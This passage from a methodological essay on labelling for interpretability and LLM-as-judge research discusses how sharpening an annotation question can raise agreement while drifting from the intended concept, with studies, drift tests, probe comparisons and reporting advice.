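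On all three datasets, the models matched people slightly better after the random rewrites than after the targeted ones. The differences were 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, and all three intervals include zero, so this is only a hint that the targeted rewrites did harm.

Han and Kim attribute the problem to the procedure having no information about how people understood a disputed criterion. The editor may settle on a reading that is clear and consistent but isn't the one the human annotators used. They suggest using disagreement to find the unclear criteria, then choosing the new wording by consulting the instructions the annotators received or a few of their labels.

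That advice seems sound, but the flat result may have another cause. The table shows how well the combined answer of all five models matches people. If the models' errors on SummEval were partly independent, averaging had already removed some of them before the rewrite, leaving less for a clearer criterion to improve. A project that used a single model to annotate might have gained more. The expert ratings also contain errors, which limit how well any model can match them.

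The study has other limits:

- The interval on SummEval still allows a small gain or a small loss, and Han and Kim didn't test whether the two rubrics were equivalent.
- Three of the five models and the editor are Claude models, which may read the editor's wording alike.
- The editor rewrote only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items, and none of the five had worked examples.
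- The editor had only one attempt at each criterion, so repeated revision might do better.

In a check before the main experiment, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna made the same error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information. Both models marked it as met for a reply that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku's explanation correctly described the reply as failing, but the label that followed was the opposite. An agreement score would count these two wrong labels in the rubric's favour.

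### What models share and people don't

Han and Kim's result raises the question of how much of the agreement between models reflects judgements that people share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) studied this with 42 models, counting trained and adjusted versions separately, on two benchmarks in Indian languages. Its clearest evidence comes from five of the models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) on one benchmark, where three people had rated each of 1,182 answers.

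| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The numbers are average correlations between pairs of raters. On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did. But the correlation between a model and a person was only 58% of the correlation between two people on the first rubric, and 66% on the second. On task quality, which covered requirements that a rater could verify, it was 88%.

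Independent errors can't explain the gap. If models and people measured the same thing and made independent errors, the correlation between a model and a person would be the geometric mean of the correlation between two models and the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability, that is √(0.356 × 0.357), or about 0.36, but the actual correlation was 0.21. Something besides people's notion of acceptability must therefore be making the models' ratings similar.

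Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the ratings of several models and compared the result with the average of two people. They report angles, which convert to approximate correlations as follows:

| What they rated | One model | Five models averaged | Projected limit with unlimited models | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
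| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging across models helped a lot, so some of their errors were independent. Most of the improvement came from the first five models. On the subjective rubrics, even the projected limit of averaging doesn't match human judgments as well as one other person does, though the difference is tiny for hallucinations. This comparison favors the models, because an average of many people would also do better than one person.

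On the second benchmark, which covers health advice, the models chose the better of two answers. Their kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The researchers couldn't compare these values with agreement between people, because the dataset had merged its human ratings.

The study didn't sharpen any questions, so it can't show that sharpening causes this pattern. It does show that agreement can be high because models share a tendency that people don't. The gap ranged from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali, and only one rubric was verifiable. GPT-4 is also an old model. Mukherjee and colleagues can't tell whether the models fail to detect what people care about or detect it and give it less weight.

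### When agreement and validity rise together

Sharpening can improve both agreement between annotators and agreement with the verdicts. Suppose the researcher with the 200 replies had written a guideline to answer yes if a reasonable user would come away with a false belief that matters to their question, even if every statement in the reply is true. If each annotator then caught 56 of the misleading replies and wrongly flagged 5 others, again with independent errors, the kappa between annotators would be 0.80 and the kappa with the verdicts 0.89. One annotator would do slightly better than a majority of three did with the vague question.

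He and colleagues' fuller codebooks, Sharma and colleagues' short examples and Huynh and colleagues' scored essays each brought at least some models closer to human labels. This material came from people who knew the task or from texts that people had already scored, so it contained information about the intended reading. Han and Kim's editor did not have that information.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, offer evidence that agreement between models can help even without human labels. They used it to decide which criteria to discard. For each criterion, they calculated a measurability score:

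q = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

Here *n* is the number of cases the models judged and *a* is the number on which all of them agreed. A criterion with full agreement on nine of ten cases scores 10/12, or 0.83, and one with full agreement on eight scores 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the first. The final label for each remaining criterion is the models' majority answer.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the kappa between the models' majority answers and the human labels was 0.604 without a filter, 0.661 with a threshold of 0.5, and 0.743 with a threshold of 0.8. So the majority answers were, on the whole, less reliable on the criteria that models disputed.

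This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the filtered rubric measures legal quality better. The kappa of 0.743 covers only the criteria that survived, so it rose much as a student's average rises when the teacher removes the hardest questions. If the discarded criteria covered the subtler parts of legal work, the shorter rubric would measure a narrower concept more accurately. Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria that annotators can apply consistently from criteria that experts would endorse.

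The measurability score was also a weak predictor of how well individual criteria matched human labels on JudgmentBench, with a correlation of only 0.127. The correlations were 0.589 and 0.558 on two sets of financial tasks, but a language model produced the reference labels for those. The models also shared a bias toward answering yes, doing so in 55.6% to 62.9% of cases, compared with 47.1% for people. The filter didn't fully remove this difference, and it requires at least three models.

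Han and Kim used much the same signal to choose criteria for rewriting. The two results are consistent if disagreement shows where the labels are unreliable but not what the right answer is. A researcher could then discard or flag the disputed criteria using disagreement alone, but would need outside evidence to rewrite them.

### The attenuation paradox

Psychologists who design tests call the consistency of a test's scores its reliability, and they usually treat it as a requirement for validity. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* gives the mathematical reason, which is that a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability.

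The invented example follows this rule closely. With the vague question, the kappa between annotators is 0.47. Its square root, 0.68, is the upper limit on their kappa with the verdicts, and they reach it because all their errors are random. The false-statement question raises the limit to nearly 1, but the kappa with the verdicts falls to 0.57, so greater agreement between annotators doesn't necessarily increase validity.

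Validity can also fall because reliability rises, even if every item measures the right thing. The psychologist Jane Loevinger drew attention to this effect in 1954 and called it the attenuation paradox. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces the idea to earlier work by Gulliksen and Tucker and explains how it arises. If the answers on a test of ten equally difficult sums correlate perfectly, anyone who gets one sum right gets them all right, so the only possible scores are 0 and 10. The test is perfectly consistent, but it can only divide people into two groups. If the answers correlate less strongly, people get a range of scores, which gives more information about how good they are at arithmetic.

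Test theorists disagreed about how much this mattered. According to *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Davis denied any conflict between reliable items and efficient measurement, while Humphreys accepted the paradox and rejected the theory of test scores that produced it. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that the usual correlation coefficient was the wrong one for this purpose. The paradox still occurred with a better coefficient, but in a smaller range of cases, and Lord thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurred in real tests.

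For concept questions, the paradox matters most when several subquestions make up a graded score. If five subquestions about flattery always receive the same answer as each other, they can separate flattering replies from the rest, but not mild flattery from extreme flattery. A researcher who needs only a yes or no for each text loses less.

Psychologists now also use the name for a loss of content. In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) explain that choosing items because they correlate strongly produces a scale that covers only a narrow part of the concept. A health knowledge test made this way might, for example, fill up with anatomy questions and lose those about nutrition. The researchers built three 75-item health knowledge tests from a pool of 241 questions, one to favour consistency, one to favour coverage, and one to balance the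 two. They conclude that a search procedure that considers both goals together can find a reasonable compromise.

Their item pool shows how hard it is to avoid every form of narrowing. Before building the tests, they removed 32 of 273 questions because three raters didn't all assign them to the same one of five health areas. That kept the areas distinct but probably removed questions that connect them.

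### Does a sharper concept change the subject?

Philosophers have debated since the 1950s whether a more exact concept can answer questions about the original one. Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. The new concept needs explicit rules for its use. Pinder (2018) explains in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that Carnap also wanted it to be simple, similar enough to stand in for the old concept in most cases, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws.

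One of Carnap's examples is replacing "warmer", judged by touch, with temperature. An object that feels warmer usually has a higher temperature, there is a clear rule for measuring temperature with a thermometer, and physicists can use temperature in laws about gases.

Carnap allowed a new concept to cover different cases from the one it replaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap gives the example of whales, which the everyday concept of a fish once included. Biologists excluded them because a concept without whales was more useful for their research. On this view, a replacement can be better or worse for a given purpose, but no replacement is uniquely correct. The supplement also describes a preliminary step in which the researcher uses examples and informal explanations to identify which uses of the old concept the new one should preserve.

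This helps distinguish drift from a deliberate change. The false-statement question is exact and simple, but it reverses the considered verdict on 35 of the 200 replies. A researcher who studies how models encode truth could reasonably accept those reversals, as biologists accepted that whales would no longer count as fish. For a researcher who wants to detect misleading chatbots, the 20 replies that mislead without a false statement are among the most important to classify correctly.

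Sometimes the easily checked concept is the right choice. Brun (2016) mentions the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs, whose scale defines hardness by which minerals scratch which others. Glass is hard by this test, although it shatters when dropped. The definition leaves out much of what people mean by "hard", but it works well for identifying minerals.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that applying this method to philosophical problems about everyday concepts only serves "to change the subject" instead of solving them. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs but too crude for some. He added that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a precise cutting instrument of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife.

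In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) sides with Carnap overall but finds this reply inadequate, because the person Strawson has in mind is puzzled by the everyday concept, while the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives. Pinder adds that Strawson's objection is subtler than the slogan about changing the subject. People use everyday concepts for many purposes, from arguing in court to describing how things feel, and these uses cause the puzzles. A concept made for a narrower purpose may avoid a puzzle without explaining it. For instance, if the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, a thermometer reading doesn't settle whether it is "really" warm.

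Maher offers a better defence, and its three points all apply to concept questions. Trying to state a problem exactly often reveals that the original was ambiguous or incomplete. If the exact concept matches the everyday one in known cases, that is some reason to expect them to match in new ones. And a researcher can translate an argument about the exact concept back into everyday terms and check whether it still makes sense.

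Maher's own example is the philosopher Jean Nicod's claim that seeing something that is both F and G makes the law "All F are G" more probable. Stating this exactly showed that whether it is true depends on what else one already knows, which Nicod hadn't specified. Maher then defined an exact version of confirmation, proved that the corresponding claim is false if there is no background evidence, and showed that the proof also makes sense in ordinary language.

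An interpretability researcher gets the first benefit whether or not the new question is any good, because trying to define "mislead" reveals the choice between intention and effect. The expectation that a match will continue in new cases is weaker, because it fails in the same way the ruler does when the blocks change. Translating back means reading the texts that a probe flags and asking whether they mislead in the ordinary sense, which would quickly reveal the honest mistakes. *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* sides with Strawson against Maher's defence.

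Strawson's objection is strongest when a paper sharpens a question but keeps the old name for the result. The researcher in the invented example could avoid the objection by keeping the false-statement labels and reporting only that the model represents false statements, a claim the labels fit almost perfectly.

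## Testing for drift and deciding how far to sharpen

A researcher can detect drift by comparing the answers to each version of a question with verdicts that don't depend on its wording. The researcher has to record these verdicts before sharpening the question, because someone who has spent a week writing rules about misleading replies will tend to judge new replies by those rules.

### The drift test

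1. Before writing the guideline, read a sample of texts, decide on a considered verdict for each, and write down the reason in a sentence. Do the same for a second sample and put it away.
2. Have the annotators answer every version of the question for the first sample.
3. For each version, calculate the agreement between annotators and the share of answers that match the verdicts.
4. Read every text where an answer and the verdict differ.
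5. Stop when agreement rises but the match doesn't, and go back to the last version that improved the match.

The second sample is for testing the final version, because a researcher who has read the mismatches in step 4 will write rules that fit those mismatches.

This is how the test would work for the invented example of 200 chatbot replies, with one annotator's answers scored against the verdicts:

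| Version | Kappa between annotators | Match with the verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the reply mislead the user?" | 0.47 | 86.5% | ±4.7 points |
| The same question with a guideline about false beliefs | 0.80 | 95.5% | ±2.9 points |
| "Does the reply contain a false statement?" | almost 1 | 82.5% | ±5.3 points |

The researcher keeps the guideline because it improves both figures, but drops the false-statement question because it improves only agreement. If the study will use the majority answer of three annotators, the researcher should score that answer instead of each annotator's, since combining answers removes some errors.

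The margin for a match rate *p* on *n* texts is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 verdicts and 83% matched, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 88%. Halving the margin would take 800 verdicts. With 50 verdicts, it would be about 10 points, which is too wide to detect most changes.

When two versions answer the same texts, an exact McNemar test gives a fairer comparison, because it counts only the texts on which one version matches the verdict and the other doesn't. Suppose a new version gains 12 matches and loses 2. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result (p = 0.013). If the new version instead gained 35 and lost 25, the net gain would still be 10, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

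Like raw agreement, a single match rate can mislead when the concept is rare. The researcher should report the match separately for yes and no verdicts, and add texts that are likely to be positive. The separate rates have wider margins of error. For example, the false-statement question finds 40 of the 60 misleading replies, or 67%, with a margin of 12 points.

### What happens without outside verdicts

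*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a rubric can drift when a model revises it alone. In the main task, a model judged reports about the security of simulated cloud systems by answering a list of yes/no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed a hand-written list for gaps and ambiguity in four rounds, without seeing any labels. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and to 11% in another. Most of the new checks required advice on how to fix the problems, which the task hadn't asked for.

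In another attempt, a model tried to repair a list of checks that passed only 5.6% of correct reports. It wrote its own test reports with intended answers, then revised the checks whenever a judge disagreed with those answers. The judge agreed on 71 or 72 of the 72 tests in every round, but after three rounds the list still passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model had written the tests to the same mistaken standard as the checks. A single revision using 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to 81–83%.

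Checking a revision against verdicts reveals drift only in the kinds of text those verdicts cover. Asgari and colleagues tried accepting a revision only if it did little or no damage on labelled reports from four of the cloud systems. One revision passed because it changed no results there, but it cut the share of correct reports accepted on the other eight systems from 96% to 71%. The cloud reports were synthetic, and all the judges and revisers were Claude models, although self-review also caused drift on two datasets with human labels.

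### When the researcher changes their mind

A mismatch doesn't always mean that the guideline is wrong. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for changes in people's criteria as they grade more texts. In the study, nine practitioners wrote and tested criteria for a language model that picked out well-known entities from tweets. The participants had to grade outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading.

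Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns. They may have realized their rule was too strict or got used to the model's mistakes. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

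Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs. Their evidence is limited to nine people who each used the tool for up to 40 minutes. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) had already described the general problem in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, calling it "concept evolution" and warning that it makes labels inconsistent.

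Later studies show that judgements also vary without any clear change of criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when repeated ratings are identical, was only 0.59. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance. One person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view had changed.

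When annotators label the same items twice, the direction of their changes helps distinguish noise from drift. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. The first kept 61 labels and the second kept 67. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like noise. Seven changes in the same direction would have suggested that the annotator had become stricter or more lenient.

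This variation can inflate the match rate if a researcher rereads only the mismatches. When the answer is yes or no, changing the verdict on a mismatched text always makes it a match. Suppose the researcher rereads the 35 replies on which the verdicts differ from the answers to the false-statement question, and reverses 20% of the verdicts at random. Seven mismatches disappear, and the match rate rises from 82.5% to 86% although nothing has improved. The researcher should therefore mix the mismatches with texts that matched, hide the earlier verdicts and the guideline's answers, and wait a few weeks before rereading.

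If the researcher rereads a mismatched text, keeps the same verdict and can say what the guideline overlooks, the guideline is probably at fault. A changed verdict needs a reason that concerns the target concept and applies to other texts too. For example, suppose the researcher had decided that a reply with an honest mistake about a date wasn't misleading, but on rereading notices that the date is an application deadline, which a user who believed the reply would miss. If the target concept is about what users come to believe, the original verdict was wrong, and the researcher should recheck all 200 replies for similar mistakes, including those that matched. Matching the guideline and increasing agreement between annotators are not good reasons to change a verdict.

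A colleague who knows the study's purpose but hasn't read the guideline can provide a further check. If the colleague independently reaches the new verdict, the researcher is less likely to have simply absorbed the guideline.

### Recording a deliberate change

When researchers deliberately change the concept, they should save both versions of the definition, the labels under each, and the date and reason for the change. They should also count the labels that changed in each direction, because opposite changes can mostly cancel out in the overall share of positive labels. Mamaev and colleagues compared labels from Gemma and Sonnet under the 2021 and 2024 editions of the Crowd Counting Consortium's rules. Under the later edition, the share of texts labelled as protests was 7.3 percentage points lower with Gemma but only 1.7 points lower with Sonnet, even though 20.3% of Sonnet's labels changed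 and only 9.7% of Gemma's did.

Changing a definition doesn't always require relabelling everything. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives the example of a rule that flags payments above 5,000. Lowering the threshold to 3,000 can affect only payments between the two amounts. The paper's system stores each version of a definition and uses such reasoning to find the affected records. In tests on several kinds of data, it had to reprocess 14.7% of the old records.

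The same logic applies to a plain-language guideline, though less strictly. A new exclusion rule for envy should only change labels from yes to no, so the researcher can start by relabelling the texts labelled yes. But a language model may also change labels that the rule shouldn't affect, so it is worth relabelling a sample of the texts labelled no.

Recording answers to subquestions makes it easier to change later what a label covers. *Machine Teaching* (2017) describes someone who labels web pages about botanical gardens as "gardening" and later decides that they don't belong. If those pages had their own label from the start, the person could relabel them all without rereading them. Similarly, the researcher with the 200 replies could record whether each one misleads through a false statement, an omission or an honest mistake.

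The report should also say which way a change is likely to push the results, which is easy to get wrong. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), annotators coded chatbot responses as principled or as capitulation. Agreement in the pilot was too low, so the researchers tightened the rubric, partly by making "capitulation" the default for ambiguous cases. They published the original coding in an appendix, which is good practice, but they describe the capitulation rate under the new rubric as a lower bound. This seems backwards, because counting doubtful cases as capitulation should make the rate too high.

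### Repeatable scores and what they measure

Researchers can sometimes compare the labels with another measure of the same concept. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI. For 348 of them, the same person or organization had also answered a survey about AI safety, rights and explainability. A language model, Qwen3.5, scored each text from 0 to 5 on the same three concerns.

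The researchers ran the model five times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between runs was 0.994 to 0.996, so the scores were almost perfectly repeatable. But the scores' correlations with the survey answers were only 0.029 for safety, 0.176 for rights and 0.097 for explainability. Running one model repeatedly with the same prompt shows whether its answers are stable, but not whether another model would agree or what the scores measure.

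Batzdorfer and Santagiustina propose four diagnostic questions:

| Diagnostic question | What they found |
|---|---|
| **Construct correspondence:** Do the scores and the comparison measure refer to the same thing? | The prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. |
| **Convergent and discriminant validity:** Do the scores correlate with the matching measure, and more strongly than with measures of related concepts? | The rights scores correlated at 0.177 with survey answers about rights, but also at 0.162 with answers about explainability. |
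| **Systematic divergence:** Do the differences between the measures follow a pattern? | Business associations expressed more concern in their texts than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less. |
| **Downstream robustness:** Do expected relationships hold across subgroups and methods of analysis? | Respondents who were very concerned about safety also supported explainability more strongly, whether or not their texts and survey answers diverged. |

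The first question partly explains the failure. An organization may discuss safety at length because regulators expect it to, without being especially worried. The fourth result provides little evidence about the text scores, because both of the variables it relates came from the survey. The researchers used the text scores only to divide the respondents into groups.

Answering the second question takes two checks. A convergent check tests whether the labels agree with another measure of the same concept, and a discriminant check tests whether they agree less with measures of neighbouring concepts. For misleading replies, the researcher could quiz users after each reply and see whether the labels predict false beliefs. Labels from the false-statement question might do reasonably well on the convergent check, because most misleading replies also contain false statements. They would fail the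 discriminant check, because they match a list of false statements almost perfectly and users' beliefs less well. Similarly, a probe for envy should respond more to envy than to admiration or general unhappiness.

Rewriting the prompt to predict the survey answers, with scale descriptions and examples, barely helped, and the correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina avoided repeated tuning to the survey answers. They warn that a measure tuned to a benchmark can do well on held-out data and still capture the benchmark's peculiarities rather than the concept. Tuning to considered verdicts carries the same risk, so a high match shows only that the labels reproduce one researcher's judgement. A second kind of evidence, such as the quiz, strengthens the claim that they capture the concept.

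The study covers one consultation and one model, and the survey answers may have their own biases. It shows that the two measures aren't interchangeable, but the text scores could still be useful for studying what organizations say in public.

### Repeating the analysis under several definitions

When several definitions fit the target concept equally well and the verdicts aren't enough to choose between them, the researcher can run the whole analysis under each one. *What Is Civil War?* (Sambanis, 2004) is a good model. Political scientists disagreed about how many deaths make a conflict a civil war, when a war starts and ends, and how to separate civil wars from other wars. As a result, one list had 58 civil wars starting between 1960 and 1993, and another had 116.

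Sambanis fitted the same statistical model to 12 codings of when wars began, without changing the explanatory variables or their data sources. The table shows the range of some of the coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the risk of war rises with that factor. The factors have different units, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

| Factor | Lowest coefficient | Highest coefficient |
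|---|---|---|
| Income per person | −0.114 | −0.039 |
| Population | 0.076 | 0.116 |
| Political instability | 0.131 | 0.382 |
| Oil exports | −0.060 | 0.371 |
| Ethnic diversity | −0.006 | 0.524 |
| Economic growth | −1.218 | 0.816 |

Poorer and more populous countries had a higher risk under all 12 codings, although the income coefficient varied almost threefold. The results for oil exports, ethnic diversity and economic growth depended on the coding. A researcher who used only one coding could have reported a finding about ethnic diversity that disappeared under another.

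A difference in results between codings can itself be a finding. Ethnic diversity was clearly related to conflict under the coding that included all armed conflicts, but much less so under those restricted to civil wars. Sambanis could attribute part of this difference to the number of deaths required for a conflict to count, because the same team had coded both the broad and narrow versions of one list.

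A result that holds under every definition may still come from a flaw the definitions share. Most of the lists required a fixed minimum number of deaths, often 1,000, which a conflict in a large country reaches more easily. Sambanis suspected that this explained part of the population result. When he also counted wars that began while another was under way in the same country, population was no longer significant for a list with a threshold of only 200 deaths. The definitions in such a test should therefore differ in the features most likely to affect the result.

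Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis later built a new list of civil wars based on the idea that a civil war ruptures a state's sovereignty. Repeating several published studies with this list often overturned or weakened the original results.

### Comparing the probes

In interpretability research, the equivalent is to train one probe for each definition on the same texts and activations. The researcher can then check which claims hold for all the probes, such as claims about which layer represents the concept best or how steering with each probe's direction affects the model.

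The cosine similarity between the probes' directions needs a baseline, because even two probes trained on labels from the same definition will differ somewhat if they use different halves of the data. If the similarity is 0.85 between those two probes and 0.84 between probes whose labels come from different definitions, changing the definition has made little detectable difference to the direction.

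Even a high similarity can hide an important disagreement. In the simplified model of the 200 replies, where one activation marks misleading replies and the other marks false statements, the considered verdicts gave the direction (1, 0.56) and the false-statement labels gave (0.59, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.86, but the two probes rank the disputed replies in opposite orders:

| Reply | Score from the verdict probe | Score from the false-statement probe |
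|---|---|---|
| Misleads without a false statement, such as the recommendation of the recalled car | 1 | 0.59 |
| Contains an honest mistake but doesn't mislead | 0.56 | 1 |

Low similarity between two probes' directions doesn't alone prove that the definitions matter, because many different directions can fit the same labels. The researcher should therefore run both probes on the same held-out texts and calculate how often their answers differ, as with two sets of labels. The texts on which the definitions disagree need a separate score. Scoring both probes against the considered verdicts then shows which one follows the target concept more closely.

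### Alternatives to a sharper question

If further sharpening no longer improves the match, the remaining disagreement may need a different approach.

| Option | When to prefer it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More annotators | Annotators share the concept but make unrelated mistakes | Doesn't correct errors that they share |
| Graded labels | The concept comes in degrees, or the claim is about its strength | Annotators may use the scale differently |
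| Several acceptable answers per text | The researcher is choosing an annotating model, and people often find both answers reasonable | Doesn't give a probe a single label |
| The vague and sharp questions side by side | Readers care about the everyday concept, but the sharp question supports a clearer claim | The two results may conflict |

Graded labels suit an embedding or probe meant to predict how strongly a text expresses envy. Sambanis similarly suggests recording the level of political violence in each country and year instead of deciding whether it counts as a war. A yes/no label is still better for a claim about a category, such as whether a reply contains a false statement.

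When the sharp question leaves out something important, it is often most honest to report results for both it and the broader question. For example, a paper could report that its probe detects false statements almost perfectly but finds only two-thirds of misleading replies. Readers can then decide whether the probe is good enough for their purpose.

Further sharpening is best when the claim depends on one exact concept and a new rule could still fix the cause of the mismatches. If the mismatches are borderline cases with no common pattern, another rule will probably just make an arbitrary choice look principled.

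### What a paper should report

With the following information, readers can judge both the labels and the claim about the model:

- **The question:** the target concept, the exact wording, the full guideline, the worked examples, the aggregation rule and, for a model annotator, its version and prompt.
- **The verdicts:** who gave them, whether they came before the guideline, how the researcher chose the texts, and how many verdicts changed when the researcher judged the texts again.
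- **The scores for every version:** agreement between annotators and the match with the verdicts, separately for yes and no, with margins.
- **The mismatches:** a few typical texts on which the final labels and the verdicts differ, and any pattern among them.
- **Unclear texts:** the share labelled borderline or "cannot tell", the rule for converting those labels to yes or no, and the number of texts removed.
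- **Deliberate changes:** the old and new definitions, the reason for each change, and how many labels changed in each direction.
- **Other definitions:** definition sensitivity, the paraphrase floor, and which findings about the model survive under each definition.
- **The claim:** a name for the probe or feature that fits the final question, even if the project began with a broader concept.
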